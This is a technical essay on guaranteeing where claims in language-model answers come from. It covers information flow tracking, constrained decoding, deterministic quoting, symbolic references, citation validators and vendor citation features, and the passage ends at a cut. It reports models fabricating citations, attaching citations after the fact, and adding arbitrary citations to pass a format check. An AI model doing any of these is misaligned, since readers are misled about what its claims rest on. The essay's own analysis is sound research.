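# Enforcing claim-to-source provenance in generated text with information flow tracking

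## What would it mean to guarantee where a claim came from?

A claim, as used here, is a statement that could be true or false and that a reader could check. Claim-to-source provenance is the link between a claim and the document it came from. Human authors supply this link with footnotes. Language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, can print citations beside their sentences, but they generate citations the same way they generate sentences and can get either wrong. Information flow tracking, a technique from computer security, labels pieces of data and follows the labels through a program, so that every output carries a list of the inputs it may depend on. If this technique worked on language models, a system could refuse to print any claim that lacked a reliable record of its source.

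### Answers from retrieved documents

The usual way to make a model answer from documents is retrieval-augmented generation, a term Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frozen language model coupled with an outside collection of text that people can update without retraining the model. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search program called the retriever picks out passages that share words with the question or resemble it in meaning. The system puts those passages and the question in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model writes its answer. In older systems the designer fixes the order of these steps, while in agentic systems the model chooses during the run whether to search,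 what to search for and how often.

That procedure does not produce citations. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, note that standard retrieval-augmented generation does not support attribution by itself, so designers have to add a mechanism for it. Often they just number the passages and instruct the model in the prompt to print the numbers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review that covers the commercial retrieval tools of Amazon, OpenAI and Google, classes their citations as attributions that the model generates and nobody verifies independently.

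Consider an invented case. A user asks about the history of a bridge, and the retriever returns three short documents with these contents:

- Document 1: the bridge opened in 1962.
- Document 2: the bridge closed in March 2021, with a repair budget of £3.2 million.
- Document 3: the repairs cost £4.1 million.

The model answers:

> The bridge opened in 1962. It closed in March 2021 because of corrosion. Repairs ran 28% over budget. No other closure has been recorded.

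The four sentences of this competent-looking summary relate to the documents in quite different ways. The opening year is copied from Document 1. The closing date comes from Document 2, but the cause appears in none of the three documents. The 28% doesn't appear in any of them either, though anyone can compute it from two of them: (4.1 − 3.2) / 3.2 = 0.281. The last sentence is a claim of absence, so there is no passage to point to.

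### Existence, support, origin and coverage

Suppose the system now promises that its citations are reliable. The promise could mean at least four things.

The weakest guarantee is existence, meaning that the cited passage is real and any words in quotation marks appear in it exactly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large audit of scientific references, points out that whether a reference exists has a clear yes-or-no answer. Models still fabricate references on a large scale. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 146,000 hallucinated citations in the preprints and journal articles of 2025 alone, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. For quotations, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge,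 Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines the test as a function that returns 1 if a given stretch of the output occurs word for word in the source, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary code can run that test without interpreting the text.

Support does take judgement, since a passage supports a claim if a competent reader would take the passage to back it. Worledge and colleagues use the usual test, taken from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues, which asks whether "According to P, s" is acceptable when P is the passage and s is the claim. "According to Document 1, the bridge opened in 1962" passes. "According to Document 2, the bridge closed because of corrosion" fails, even though Document 2 exists and gives the month correctly. A citation to Document 2 at the end of that sentence would look fine to a hurried reader, because Document 2 supports half of it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*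 (2026) puts this type of error, where the paper is real and its details are valid but the text does not back the claim, at the top of a three-level scale of fabrications. Neither document alone passes the test for the 28%, but the two together do if the reader accepts that the budget and the bill concern the same repairs.

A claim's origin is the source that in fact led the model to write it. That source may not support the claim. If the model mistook the budget in Document 2 for the actual cost and wrote that the repairs cost £3.2 million, Document 2 would be the origin of a claim it does not support. *ContextCite* (2024) notes that when a model misreads a passage, a method that looks for causes finds that passage, while a method that looks for supporting text finds nothing. A source can also support a claim without being its origin. The bridge may be well known, and the year 1962 may have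 appeared in the model's training data. What a model knows from training is called its parametric memory, and it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the weights do not link back to the training data by default. A model can therefore write "1962" from memory and attach a citation to Document 1 afterwards, which *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) discusses as post-rationalisation.

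Support and origin also require different evidence. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one establishes support by reading the claim and the source, and causal dependence by removing or changing the source and running the system again. The paper classifies a citation that the model prints as a "declared" link, the weakest kind, because it is only the model's own report.

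*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applies the removal test to a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system put ten passages in the prompt and allowed two citations. The citations passed an audit against the benchmark's list of correct sources. But when the researchers removed the passages one at a time and regenerated the answer, one of the cited passages had little effect, while seven uncited ones changed the output. This is only one example, and the count of seven is weak evidence because the threshold for influence follows the median score of the passages, which makes roughly half of them influential by construction. Still, the example shows that citations can pass an audit and leave out passages that shaped the answer.

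Coverage means that the guarantee extends to every claim in the answer. If a system cited Document 1 for the opening year and cited nothing else, its one citation would be correct, but most of the answer would have no source. Counting sentences is too coarse because one sentence can hold several clauses that each need a source, as the sentence about the closure does. Worledge and colleagues therefore attach sources to stretches of text marked by a start and an end position. Early results were poor even when measured by sentence. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that generative search engines fully supported only about half of their sentences.

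The claim that no other closure has been recorded is the hardest to support. Three documents that don't mention another closure are weak evidence that none took place, and the retriever chose them from a larger collection. Proper support would require something like a complete maintenance log and a reason to believe it is complete.

Guaranteeing where a claim came from does not guarantee that the claim is true. If Document 1 gives a bridge's opening year as 1962 but the bridge opened in 1963, the sentence "According to Document 1, the bridge opened in 1962" is still correct. A system with perfect provenance would repeat the mistake, but its citation would let the reader trace the mistake to Document 1.

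### Labels that follow the data

In the 1970s, computer scientists worked on the related problem of how to keep secret data from reaching a public output through any number of program steps. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Every object that holds data is labeled with a security class. A flow relation specifies which classes may pass information to which others, and a combining rule gives the class of any result computed from several objects. Under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least element above them both, called their join, and a greatest element below them both.

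One of her examples carries over directly to documents. She takes records with three properties, medical, financial and criminal, and uses every subset of the three as a class. Put the three bridge documents in place of the properties, and the labels are the eight subsets of {1, 2, 3}, from the empty set ∅ up to the full set. One label lies below another if the other contains it, and the join is the union. For any function f,

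label(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ).

A small ordinary program shows the rule at work. The labels stand on the right.

```
opened  := year_opened(doc1)                      {1}
budget  := repair_budget(doc2)                    {2}
cost    := repair_cost(doc3)                      {3}
overrun := round(100 * (cost - budget) / budget)  {2, 3}
print opened, overrun
```

Labelled data enters at sources, here the three documents, and data leaves at sinks, here the print statement. Taint tracking means following labels from sources to sinks while a program runs. The number 100 can go in the lowest class, here the empty set, because it is a constant. The copied year keeps the label {1}, and the overrun has {2, 3} because it was computed from documents 2 and 3. Database researchers do similar bookkeeping, which they call lineage, to trace a query result back to the rows behind it.

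Source labels have two limits. First, the join does not depend on the operation, so a program that computed cost − cost would label the result {3} even though the answer is zero whatever Document 3 contains. A label therefore names the documents a value *may* derive from. Second, labels do not detect mistakes. If the programmer had divided by the cost instead of the budget, the program would print 22 instead of 28 with the same label {2, 3}, which would correctly identify the sources of a number they do not support. Security researchers face a version of this problem with integrity, the protection of data from bad influences. Integrity is closer to provenance than secrecy is, because it concerns where data comes from rather than where it may go. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that the same control of flows serves both secrecy and integrity,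 but that a system can also damage integrity on its own by computing incorrectly.

### Flows without copying

In the program above every flow is explicit: the program copies or transforms data into the output. Denning's central difficulty was with implicit flows, where data only decides which output appears. Add two lines:

```
note := ""
if closures(doc1, doc2, doc3) = 1 then note := "No other closure has been recorded."
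```

The correct label for the quoted sentence is {1, 2, 3}, because the program prints it based on what all three documents contain. A tracker that followed only copying would give it the empty label, since the sentence is a constant. The label has to be the same when the test fails, because a reader who sees an empty note learns that the count was not one. That information came from the documents, even though the program never executed the assignment.

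A tracker that updates labels only when an assignment runs will miss such cases. Denning shows this with a program by Fenton. Let *a* be a protected value, either true or false, and let *b* and *c* start as false with the lowest label.

```
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If *a* is true, the program skips the first assignment, so *c* keeps its value and its low label. The second test depends only on *c*, so *b* becomes true with a low label. If *a* is false, *c* becomes true and takes on the label of *a*, but the program skips the second assignment, so *b* stays false with a low label. In both cases *b* ends up equal to *a*, but its label doesn't show that it depends on *a*. Denning's solution was to analyse the program before it runs, find all the variables that a branch could change, and insert instructions that raise their labels whether or not the branch executes.

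Agentic retrieval also has implicit flows. If one document leads the model to search for "corrosion", and the answer quotes a second document found by that search, the first document has influenced the answer even though none of its text appears there.

The property that all this bookkeeping aims at is non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 for groups of users. In the version given in Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes, one group does not interfere with another if deleting all of its commands leaves what the other group observes unchanged. For programs, Sabelfeld and Myers compare two runs that differ only in the protected input and require the same visible output. Write P(d₁, d₂, d₃) for one line of output as a function of the three documents. Document 3 does not interfere with that line if

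P(d₁, d₂, d₃) = P(d₁, d₂, d₃′) for all d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₃′.

The opening year passes this test for Documents 2 and 3, since no edit to either can alter it. The overrun fails for both. (Where a program draws random numbers, as language models usually do when they choose words, the comparison has to be between probabilities of outputs.)

If an output's label correctly leaves out Document 3, non-interference guarantees that nothing in Document 3 could have changed that output. It does not guarantee that the documents on the label did influence the output. A program that always printed "1962" would satisfy non-interference for all three documents, even though the claim came from none of them. Parametric memory behaves much like that constant. Establishing that a claim came from Document 1 requires ruling out the other sources and showing that a change to Document 1 would have changed the claim.

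### Guarantees and detection rates

Non-interference concerns all the runs a program could make, so inspecting some of them cannot establish it. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, established it by having the compiler examine the program's text before the program runs. They proved that the compiler certifies a program only if the program is secure. This guarantee is structural, meaning that it holds for every output because of how the system is built, and it does not require estimating an error rate on test data.

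Whether a program can ever produce a forbidden flow is in general undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers the question correctly for every program. Denning and Denning therefore reject any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even one that can never happen. In their example, which has the form "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z", the assignment can never run, but the compiler still refuses to certify the program. The equivalent problem in provenance is a label that names more documents than the claim needed. Labels also tend to widen with every step of a computation, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep.

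A checker is a program or model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. It offers a different kind of assurance, at best a statistical bound on how often it errs on average, under stated assumptions about the data. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between methods that embed markers in advance and methods that infer a source from the finished output. They call the conclusions of the second kind inherently probabilistic.

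Good average accuracy may well be enough for many uses, but the chance that a checker judges every claim correctly falls quickly as an answer gets longer. If a checker judges 95% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five claims in the bridge answer right, counting the date and the cause of the closure separately, is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For a report with forty claims, it is about 13%. An average can also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of claim, so a checker tested mostly on copied dates may score well and still be poor at judging claims of absence. The bound also stops applying when the data change, for instance when someone writes documents to fool the checker. Sabelfeld and Myers make the same complaint about antivirus software, which offers limited protection against new attacks because it detects patterns of known malicious behaviour.

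A structural guarantee is not automatically better. It covers only the flows included in the model of the system, and Denning and Denning leave hardware faults and covert channels to other safeguards. It can also be true but nearly useless. If a system put the label {1, 2, 3} on every sentence about the bridge, no sentence would depend on a retrieved document outside its label, but a reader could not tell from the label which document the claim about corrosion came from.

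## What can a citation slot guarantee?

Ordinary code can carry source labels exactly, as the small bridge program did, so one way to get a structural guarantee is to let such code handle part of the answer. A citation slot is a place in the output for something like a passage number, a quotation or a data value. Trusted code fills or restricts the slot, and the model still writes everything around it.

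Prompt instructions are a weak substitute for a citation slot. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models writing references without retrieval under five prompting conditions, and concluded that prompt engineering alone is unlikely to solve the problem of hallucinated citations.

### Masking names that do not exist

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities before the system picks a token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure, which doesn't require retraining the model. A program called a completion engine checks, for each token, whether adding it to the text so far would still satisfy the constraints. It returns a mask that marks each token 1 if it is allowed and 0 if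 it is not. The decoder sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero, and the system draws the next token from the rest.

For a citation, the permitted outputs are the names of the retrieved passages. Let C be the set of those names, y the text already in the slot, and p(v) the model's probability for the next token v. Set m(v) = 1 if y followed by v is the beginning of some name in C, or the whole of it, and m(v) = 0 otherwise. The constrained probability is

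q(v) = m(v) · p(v) / Σᵤ m(u) · p(u),

and the slot may close only when y is a complete name.

Engineers usually store C as a prefix tree, or trie, in which each path from the root spells one name. In an example from *MindRef* (2024), a model is writing the title "Testamentary Capacity". After "Testament", the trie allows only "and" or "ary", and choosing "ary" narrows the options again. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) credits this use of tries to De Cao and colleagues in 2021, and *LEGIT* (2026) calls it the standard way to keep generated identifiers real. C can also leave out passages that exist but are unwanted. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) gives the example of items that are too old.

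Each identifier must refer to exactly one passage. In *GRAFT* (2026), a search system for scientific papers, an identifier can map to several papers, and the system lists all of them. That does little harm in search results, but if a citation has three possible targets, the reader has to guess which one is meant.

A less obvious problem with masking is that it can hide citation errors. Suppose the model has just written that the bridge closed because of corrosion, and it opens a slot. It gives probability 0.90 to "7", 0.05 to "1", 0.03 to "2" and 0.02 to "3". There is no Document 7, so the mask removes "7" and rescales the others to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The system now always cites a real document, but half the time it cites Document 1, which has nothing to do with the closure. Without the mask, the model would usually have cited the missing Document 7, which would have exposed the problem. A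 designer can preserve some of these warnings by adding "none" to the permitted names, or by flagging slots where the permitted names had little probability before masking.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the model's reasoning held fixed, masking an answer generally improves it, because probability shifts from invalid answers to valid ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) constrained code generation with a grammar of real library features. Invented features became rarer on one benchmark, results on two others varied by model, and the share of programs that passed their tests sometimes fell. In one such case, a model had invented a parameter, and the constraint made it write valid parameters instead. I expect that masking citations will likewise help when the right name is in the set, but hide the problem when no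 name is right, as with corrosion.

Speed is rarely an obstacle to limiting a citation slot to the retrieved passages. The list of passages is short and usually stays fixed while the model writes, so grammar engines such as XGrammar and Outlines can compile the constraint ahead of time. *LEGIT* had difficulty with these engines only because its set of legal options changes at every token.

### Quotations that bypass the model

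An identifier slot controls which source the text cites, but the model still chooses the wording. Deterministic quoting also controls the wording of quotations. Matthew Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described it in 2024 with medical records and clinical guidelines in mind. Their premise was that "any information that passes through an LLM is potentially 'tainted'", so the quoted text should bypass the model.

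Their simplest version modifies an ordinary retrieval pipeline:

1. Software cuts the documents into paragraph-sized chunks and gives each a unique reference string.
2. The retriever puts chunks and reference strings together in the prompt.
3. The model writes its commentary and, wherever it wants to quote, writes a reference string followed by the quotation.
4. A separate program discards the model's version of the quotation and looks up the reference string in the index.
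5. If the string matches, the program inserts the stored text, which the interface shows in a blue box. If it doesn't, the model invented the reference and the quotation is invalid.

If the model cited Document 2 but misquoted the closing month as April, the reader would still see March. The lookup handles a missing document better than the mask does, because an invented reference fails visibly.

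The team compared this version with a standard pipeline on 60 queries, using ChatGPT 4 for both. No invented text appeared in the blue boxes, which follows from the design. The rate of hallucination outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, and answered queries rose from 83% to 88%. If these percentages count queries, the last two gains are only about one and three queries. The dataset is not public. The results are reasonable evidence that quoting this way did not make the answers worse, but weak evidence that it improved the prose around the quotations.

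A verbatim quotation can still mislead if the model picks an irrelevant chunk, or one whose qualification is in the next paragraph. Making reference strings unique also takes work, since a collection may hold several revisions of one document or many sections titled "Introduction". If two revisions share a reference string, the lookup can return an exact quotation from the wrong one.

### Field names in place of values

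A slot can also sit inside a sentence. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, introduced a method called SymGen, in which the model writes ordinary words mixed with the names of data fields. A parser then replaces each name with its value. The first sentence about the bridge would look like this:

```
template:  The bridge opened in {{ doc1.year_opened }}.
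rendered:  The bridge opened in 1962.
```

When the reader moves the cursor over "1962", the display can show which field it came from. If someone corrects the field to 1963 and renders the same template again, the sentence changes with it. The printed year therefore has Document 1 as its origin, which is more than one can say of a year that the model typed next to a citation. But the words before the slot are still the model's own:

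```
template:  The bridge closed in {{ doc1.year_opened }}.
rendered:  The bridge closed in 1962.
```

The slot here works perfectly, and the sentence is false.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried two ways of producing such templates. In direct generation, the model writes the template in one step. In indirect generation, it writes normal prose first and then converts it, which uses about twice as many tokens. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, on short biographies of fictional people, basketball reports from match statistics, obituaries of scientists, financial questions and school mathematics.

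Text quality depended on the task. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4's biographies scored 36.8 on BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with reference texts, against 32.4 for ordinary generation. Its basketball reports scored lower than ordinary generation. Without examples, the basketball reports scored 2.2 with direct generation, 4.7 with indirect generation and 4.9 with ordinary generation. On 32 financial questions, GPT-3.5's acceptable answers fell from 30 to 21, while GPT-4's fell only to 28 or 29. When a template named a field that did not exist, the parser printed "undefined". This appeared in at most 4% of outputs in each of the biography, basketball and obituary tests.

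The obituary experiment tested whether the model's memory would interfere with its use of the supplied data. The researchers chose 167 famous scientists, made versions of their data with altered facts, and had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from the data. A second step answered questions using only the finished text. Without examples, answers from SymGen's text matched the data on 71.8% of questions, against 69.1% for ordinary generation. With two examples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%. A slot prevents the model from replacing a value with one it remembers, but the researchers suggest that the symbolic texts left out slightly more information, and a missing fact counts as a wrong answer.

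Three SymGen authors judged the references in 20 basketball reports, making 9,068 annotations, to see whether the model chose the right fields. They found 99.77% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. A simple program that searched the finished text for matching values and attached their field names reached only 35.40% and 46.10%. Basketball statistics are full of repeated small numbers, so matching "7" to some field with the value 7 often finds the wrong one. This is a good argument for recording the source while the model writes the text. However, the accuracy was measured on only one kind of data, and nothing in SymGen's structure prevents the remaining errors.

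Those errors also matter for readers. The researchers asked 60 people to check basketball summaries. In some summaries, they had swapped one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. A slot allows this kind of error, in which a real value comes from the wrong field. When participants could see the field behind each number, they took 20% less time, found the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors. Faster checking is a benefit, but greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying in a feature meant to make verification reliable.

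SymGen can also put calculations in a slot, so code could compute the 28% overrun from fields in Documents 2 and 3, though the model still has to write the right formula. On 200 arithmetic problems with large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75.0% this way, 64.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text, and 79.5% when it wrote a separate program.

All this assumes that the data already has fields. The bridge documents are prose, so someone first has to extract `year_opened` from Document 1. If a language model extracts it, the value has passed through a model before it reaches the slot, and the parser can guarantee only a faithful copy of whatever the model extracted.

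### Rejecting answers without citations

None of these designs forces the model to use a slot, but a validator can. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system with such a validator, which answers questions about American tax guidance using 298 documents from the federal tax authority, California and New York. The system declines to answer if the best retrieved passage is too dissimilar to the question. Otherwise a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes an answer from the passages, and every paragraph must carry a citation with a document identifier, a page range and a chunk identifier. Code checks that the citations are present and well formed. If the check fails, the system prompts the model again with firmer instructions, and after repeated failures it abstains.

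On a set of 55 questions, all accepted answers met the format requirement, because the system releases no others. Human reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases and that 1.8% of claims appeared without evidence. The system abstained in 88% of the cases where it should have. The 94.5% is an estimate from a small sample and could be lower on other questions.

Shanivendra describes the aim as grounding every generated claim, but the code checks citations by paragraph, so all four sentences about the bridge would pass as one paragraph with a single citation to Document 1. A format check also accepts a well-formed identifier that belongs to no document, unless the code checks it against the list of retrieved passages. A model retrying because a citation was missing can satisfy the validator by adding any citation, whether or not it used that passage. Shanivendra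 reports that most rejected outputs failed because of missing or badly formatted citations, which are the failures most easily repaired this way.

### The guarantee, stated exactly

Let R be the set of passages that the system supplied for an answer. A sound slot design guarantees the following:

> For every question, every R and every possible behaviour of the model, each filled slot in the released answer shows a name, a quotation or a value that code obtained from R.

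This guarantee is strong because it covers "every possible behaviour of the model". It would hold even for a badly trained model, or for one that a hostile document had manipulated, because the model can only choose among sources that exist. It therefore settles one of the questions that a citation can blur, namely whether the cited source exists.

The guarantee does not establish that the cited document supports the sentence beside the slot, because it places no condition on that sentence. Changing "The bridge opened in 1962" to "The bridge did not open in 1962" while leaving the citation to Document 1 in place does not break the guarantee. It also holds for an answer with no slots, so coverage needs a separate rule such as Shanivendra's. The guarantee does not apply to claims that the model writes outside the slots.

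A citation slot can guarantee only part of a claim's origin. A quotation or value that code inserts has an explicit flow from a known passage, but the choice of passage is an implicit flow from everything the model read and from its weights. Under Denning's rule, the label of the printed "1962" would have to include those influences, because they determined which field appeared. Slot designs leave that flow out of the label, so readers can learn where the characters came from but not why the model put them there.

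| Design | What holds for every released answer | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Each slot names a passage in the permitted set | The list of names, the mask, and the code that detects where a slot begins and ends |
| Deterministic quoting (Invetech) | Each marked quotation reproduces one stored chunk | Text extraction, chunking, unique reference strings, the lookup and the display |
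| Symbolic references (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | Each inserted value equals the named field, or the result of the written formula | The data, whatever process filled the fields, and the parser |
| Citation validator (Shanivendra) | Each paragraph has a citation in the required format | The validator, plus a membership check if the citation has to be real |

A model can type "[Document 7]" as ordinary text, and a reader has no reason to treat it differently from a controlled citation. To prevent this, either the interface has to mark real slots in a way the model cannot reproduce in free text, as Invetech's blue boxes do, or the code has to strip anything outside a slot that looks like a citation.

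### What the vendors promise

Commercial citation features use parts of these designs, but their vendors promise very different things. Anthropic's promise is the most explicit. When a developer enables citations, the system splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences, and the model writes citations in a standard format that code parses into a location and the cited text. The feature's documentation, *Citations*, stated in May 2026 that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic's sample notebook adds that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply. This is close to deterministic quoting, and the programmer Simon Willison described it as handling the difficult parts of Yeung's pattern for the developer.

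A citation slot can guarantee that a citation exists. Anthropic's API does not guarantee that every extracted field has a value or a citation, so in November 2026 the company recommended that developers who want a source for each value use their own code to check for a value and at least one citation. A prompt that asks only for JSON, a standard data format, may return few citations or none. In May, developers could not combine citations with the company's structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed JSON layout, because citation blocks have to sit between pieces of text.

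OpenAI leaves more of the work to developers who build their own citation systems. In its guide for them, *Citation Formatting*, the model writes a source identifier between special markers and the developer's software resolves it. The recommended prompt tells the model never to invent source identifiers, but this doesn't guarantee that it won't. The sample parser that OpenAI published with the guide in June 2026 accepts any identifier made of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so it would accept "file99" when only three files exist. The guide does tell developers to validate citations before showing them, and checking identifiers against the supplied list would take a line or two of code.

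OpenAI's hosted tools parse the citation markers themselves. According to OpenAI, its web search returns the address and title of each cited page and the position in the answer where the model used it. In June 2026 the parsing for its file search failed. Developers reported in *File Citations bug in file_search citations using gpt-5.5*, a thread on the company's forum, that answers contained raw markers and the list of citations was empty. The fault put no false pointers in the list, but it left developers without usable ones for several days, until OpenAI fixed it.

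A user called dragonek later reported similar faults with a smaller model. Another user attributed them to the model failing to close its marker and then writing a second, usually invented, file number. That user proposed a grammar that would allow only the word "turn", a number, the word "file", another number and the closing marker. This would fix the format, but to rule out invented files, the grammar would also have to limit the numbers to those of files the search had returned.

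Google says the model in its search feature handles searching, processing and citing automatically. The Google guide shows annotations that link parts of the answer to web addresses, but states no guarantee that every link is valid. According to Google Cloud's technical reference, *GroundingMetadata*, each supported segment carries a list of positions in the list of retrieved sources. Code can easily detect an invalid position beyond the end of that list. Up to Gemini 2.0, the system also returned a score between 0 and 1 for how confidently each source supported the claim. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty, so developers who want an estimate of support have to produce their own.

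*Beyond Training* describes citations from Anthropic's feature, like those from other vendors, as "model-generated" and adds that none of the vendors' citations are tamper-evident. It relies on vendor documentation saved on 22 May 2026. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that documentation supports the label insofar as the model chooses the source. But the label is too coarse to describe the whole citation, because it hides the only structural guarantee on offer. In Anthropic's feature, code extracts the quoted words and the company guarantees that the pointer is valid. A developer who follows OpenAI's guide gets whatever identifier the model wrote, unless the developer's own code rejects it.

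The second half of the finding is better supported. A record is tamper-evident if a reader can detect any later change to it, usually by checking a cryptographic signature. None of the three vendors describes a signature on its citations. Google's sample response includes a signature, but it is attached to the model's reasoning step, not to the links.

How much this matters depends on who holds the source. Anthropic's customers supply the documents, so they can extract the cited character range and compare it with the quotation. The comparison should allow for spaces, because the range in the May documentation's example is one character longer than the quoted sentence. For a web page, Google Cloud's record contains the address, title and domain but not the passage, so if the page changes after the model has read it, the reader cannot tell from the record what it used to say.

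## Which claims escape the slots when the model writes freely?

Suppose the bridge system fills every slot correctly. Code inserts the opening year and the closing month, computes the overrun, and attaches three real documents to the claim of absence:

```
The bridge opened in {{ doc1.year_opened }}.
It closed in {{ doc2.month_closed }} because of corrosion.
Repairs ran {{ round(100 * (doc3.cost - doc2.budget) / doc2.budget) }}% over budget.
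No other closure has been recorded. {{ cite(doc1, doc2, doc3) }}
```

The reader sees the same four sentences as before, and each now has a real source. But the model wrote everything outside the braces, including the words that turn the values into claims. The value 1962 can only be true or false once the surrounding words make it the year of something. The model also wrote "because of corrosion", "over budget" and "no other closure" as free text.

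### How claims get past the slots

Free text can go beyond its sources in at least seven ways.

| What escapes | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A change of strength or scope | "The bridge has been closed since March 2021." Document 2 gives only the month it closed. | Support |
| Causal and contrastive words | "It closed because of corrosion." | Support, and origin too, since no document mentions corrosion |
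| Synthesis across sources | "Repairs ran over budget." The budget and the bill may cover different work. | Support, unless both documents concern the same repairs |
| A computed figure | "Repairs ran 22% over budget", from dividing by the cost. | Support; the origin is still Documents 2 and 3 |
| A claim of absence | "No other closure has been recorded." | Support |
| The choice of what to quote or omit | An answer that quotes the £3.2 million budget and leaves out the £4.1 million bill. | Coverage, because the suggestion that repairs cost £3.2 million has no source |
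| Order and emphasis | "Repairs ran 28% over budget. The bridge closed in March 2021." | Coverage, because the suggestion that overspending led to the closure has no source |

Changes of strength or scope are easy to miss because most of the sentence is right, and in law they can be harmful. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A "yes" could cite a real federal rule on appeal deadlines. But the 30-day rule is for ordinary civil appeals, and the provision next to it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

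A causal phrase such as "because of corrosion" can add a whole claim. The model may have taken it from its parametric memory or guessed it, and the slots don't record which. Contrastive words add claims less obviously. "Despite a £3.2 million repair budget, the bridge closed in March 2021" contains two facts from Document 2, but "despite" adds the claim that the money was supposed to keep the bridge open.

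Synthesis can fail even when each source supports its own part of the sentence. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long cited reports. The system credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and cited a real paper that describes such a method. Kulkarni was not an author of that paper but had written a different one on the same subject, which the report did not cite.

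In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors inside three open-source deep-research systems, where several agents pass notes to one another before one assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that combined all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. Summaries of one document at a time had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. The number of documents per summary plausibly explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it because the systems use different models.

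Computed figures are easier to confine to slots, because a system could forbid digits everywhere else. That rule would have blocked a recurring failure in TrajectoryKit, where the agent writing the report attached invented statistics to sources that did not contain them. The model could still express a figure in words, such as "nearly a third over budget".

Slots cannot support a claim that something is absent, but a search sometimes can. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, reports that Westlaw's tool answered that the opinion in *Reid v. Fargo* did not mention an earlier case about a ship called the *Hesper*. The court had expressly relied on that case. Code could have checked this claim by searching the opinion for the ship's name, because the claim concerned a single complete document. The claim about the bridge can't be checked this way because there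 is no such document to search.

Exact quotation still leaves the choice of passage to the model, as Willison concedes in *Deterministic Quoting* (2024). The Westlaw tool also reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game *Second Life*. The opinion contains almost those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Even if a slot printed the phrase exactly, with the right page number, readers would still mistake the company's announcement for a ruling. Hirsch and colleagues measured a related fault in passages that two of the systems had copied word for word from web pages. They found that 3.8% of AI-Q's passages and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had lost so much context that the full page no longer supported them.

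Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to check. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, against criteria physicians had written for each health question. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost, and stated errors for 11%. An interface can make omissions visible by listing the source claims that the answer left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such an interface and tested it with 26 researchers, who trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations but relied on its text just as much when editing.

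Claims suggested by order and emphasis leave even less to check, because each sentence in the last row of the table passes every test when read alone. The suggestion comes from reading the sentences together.

### From form to meaning

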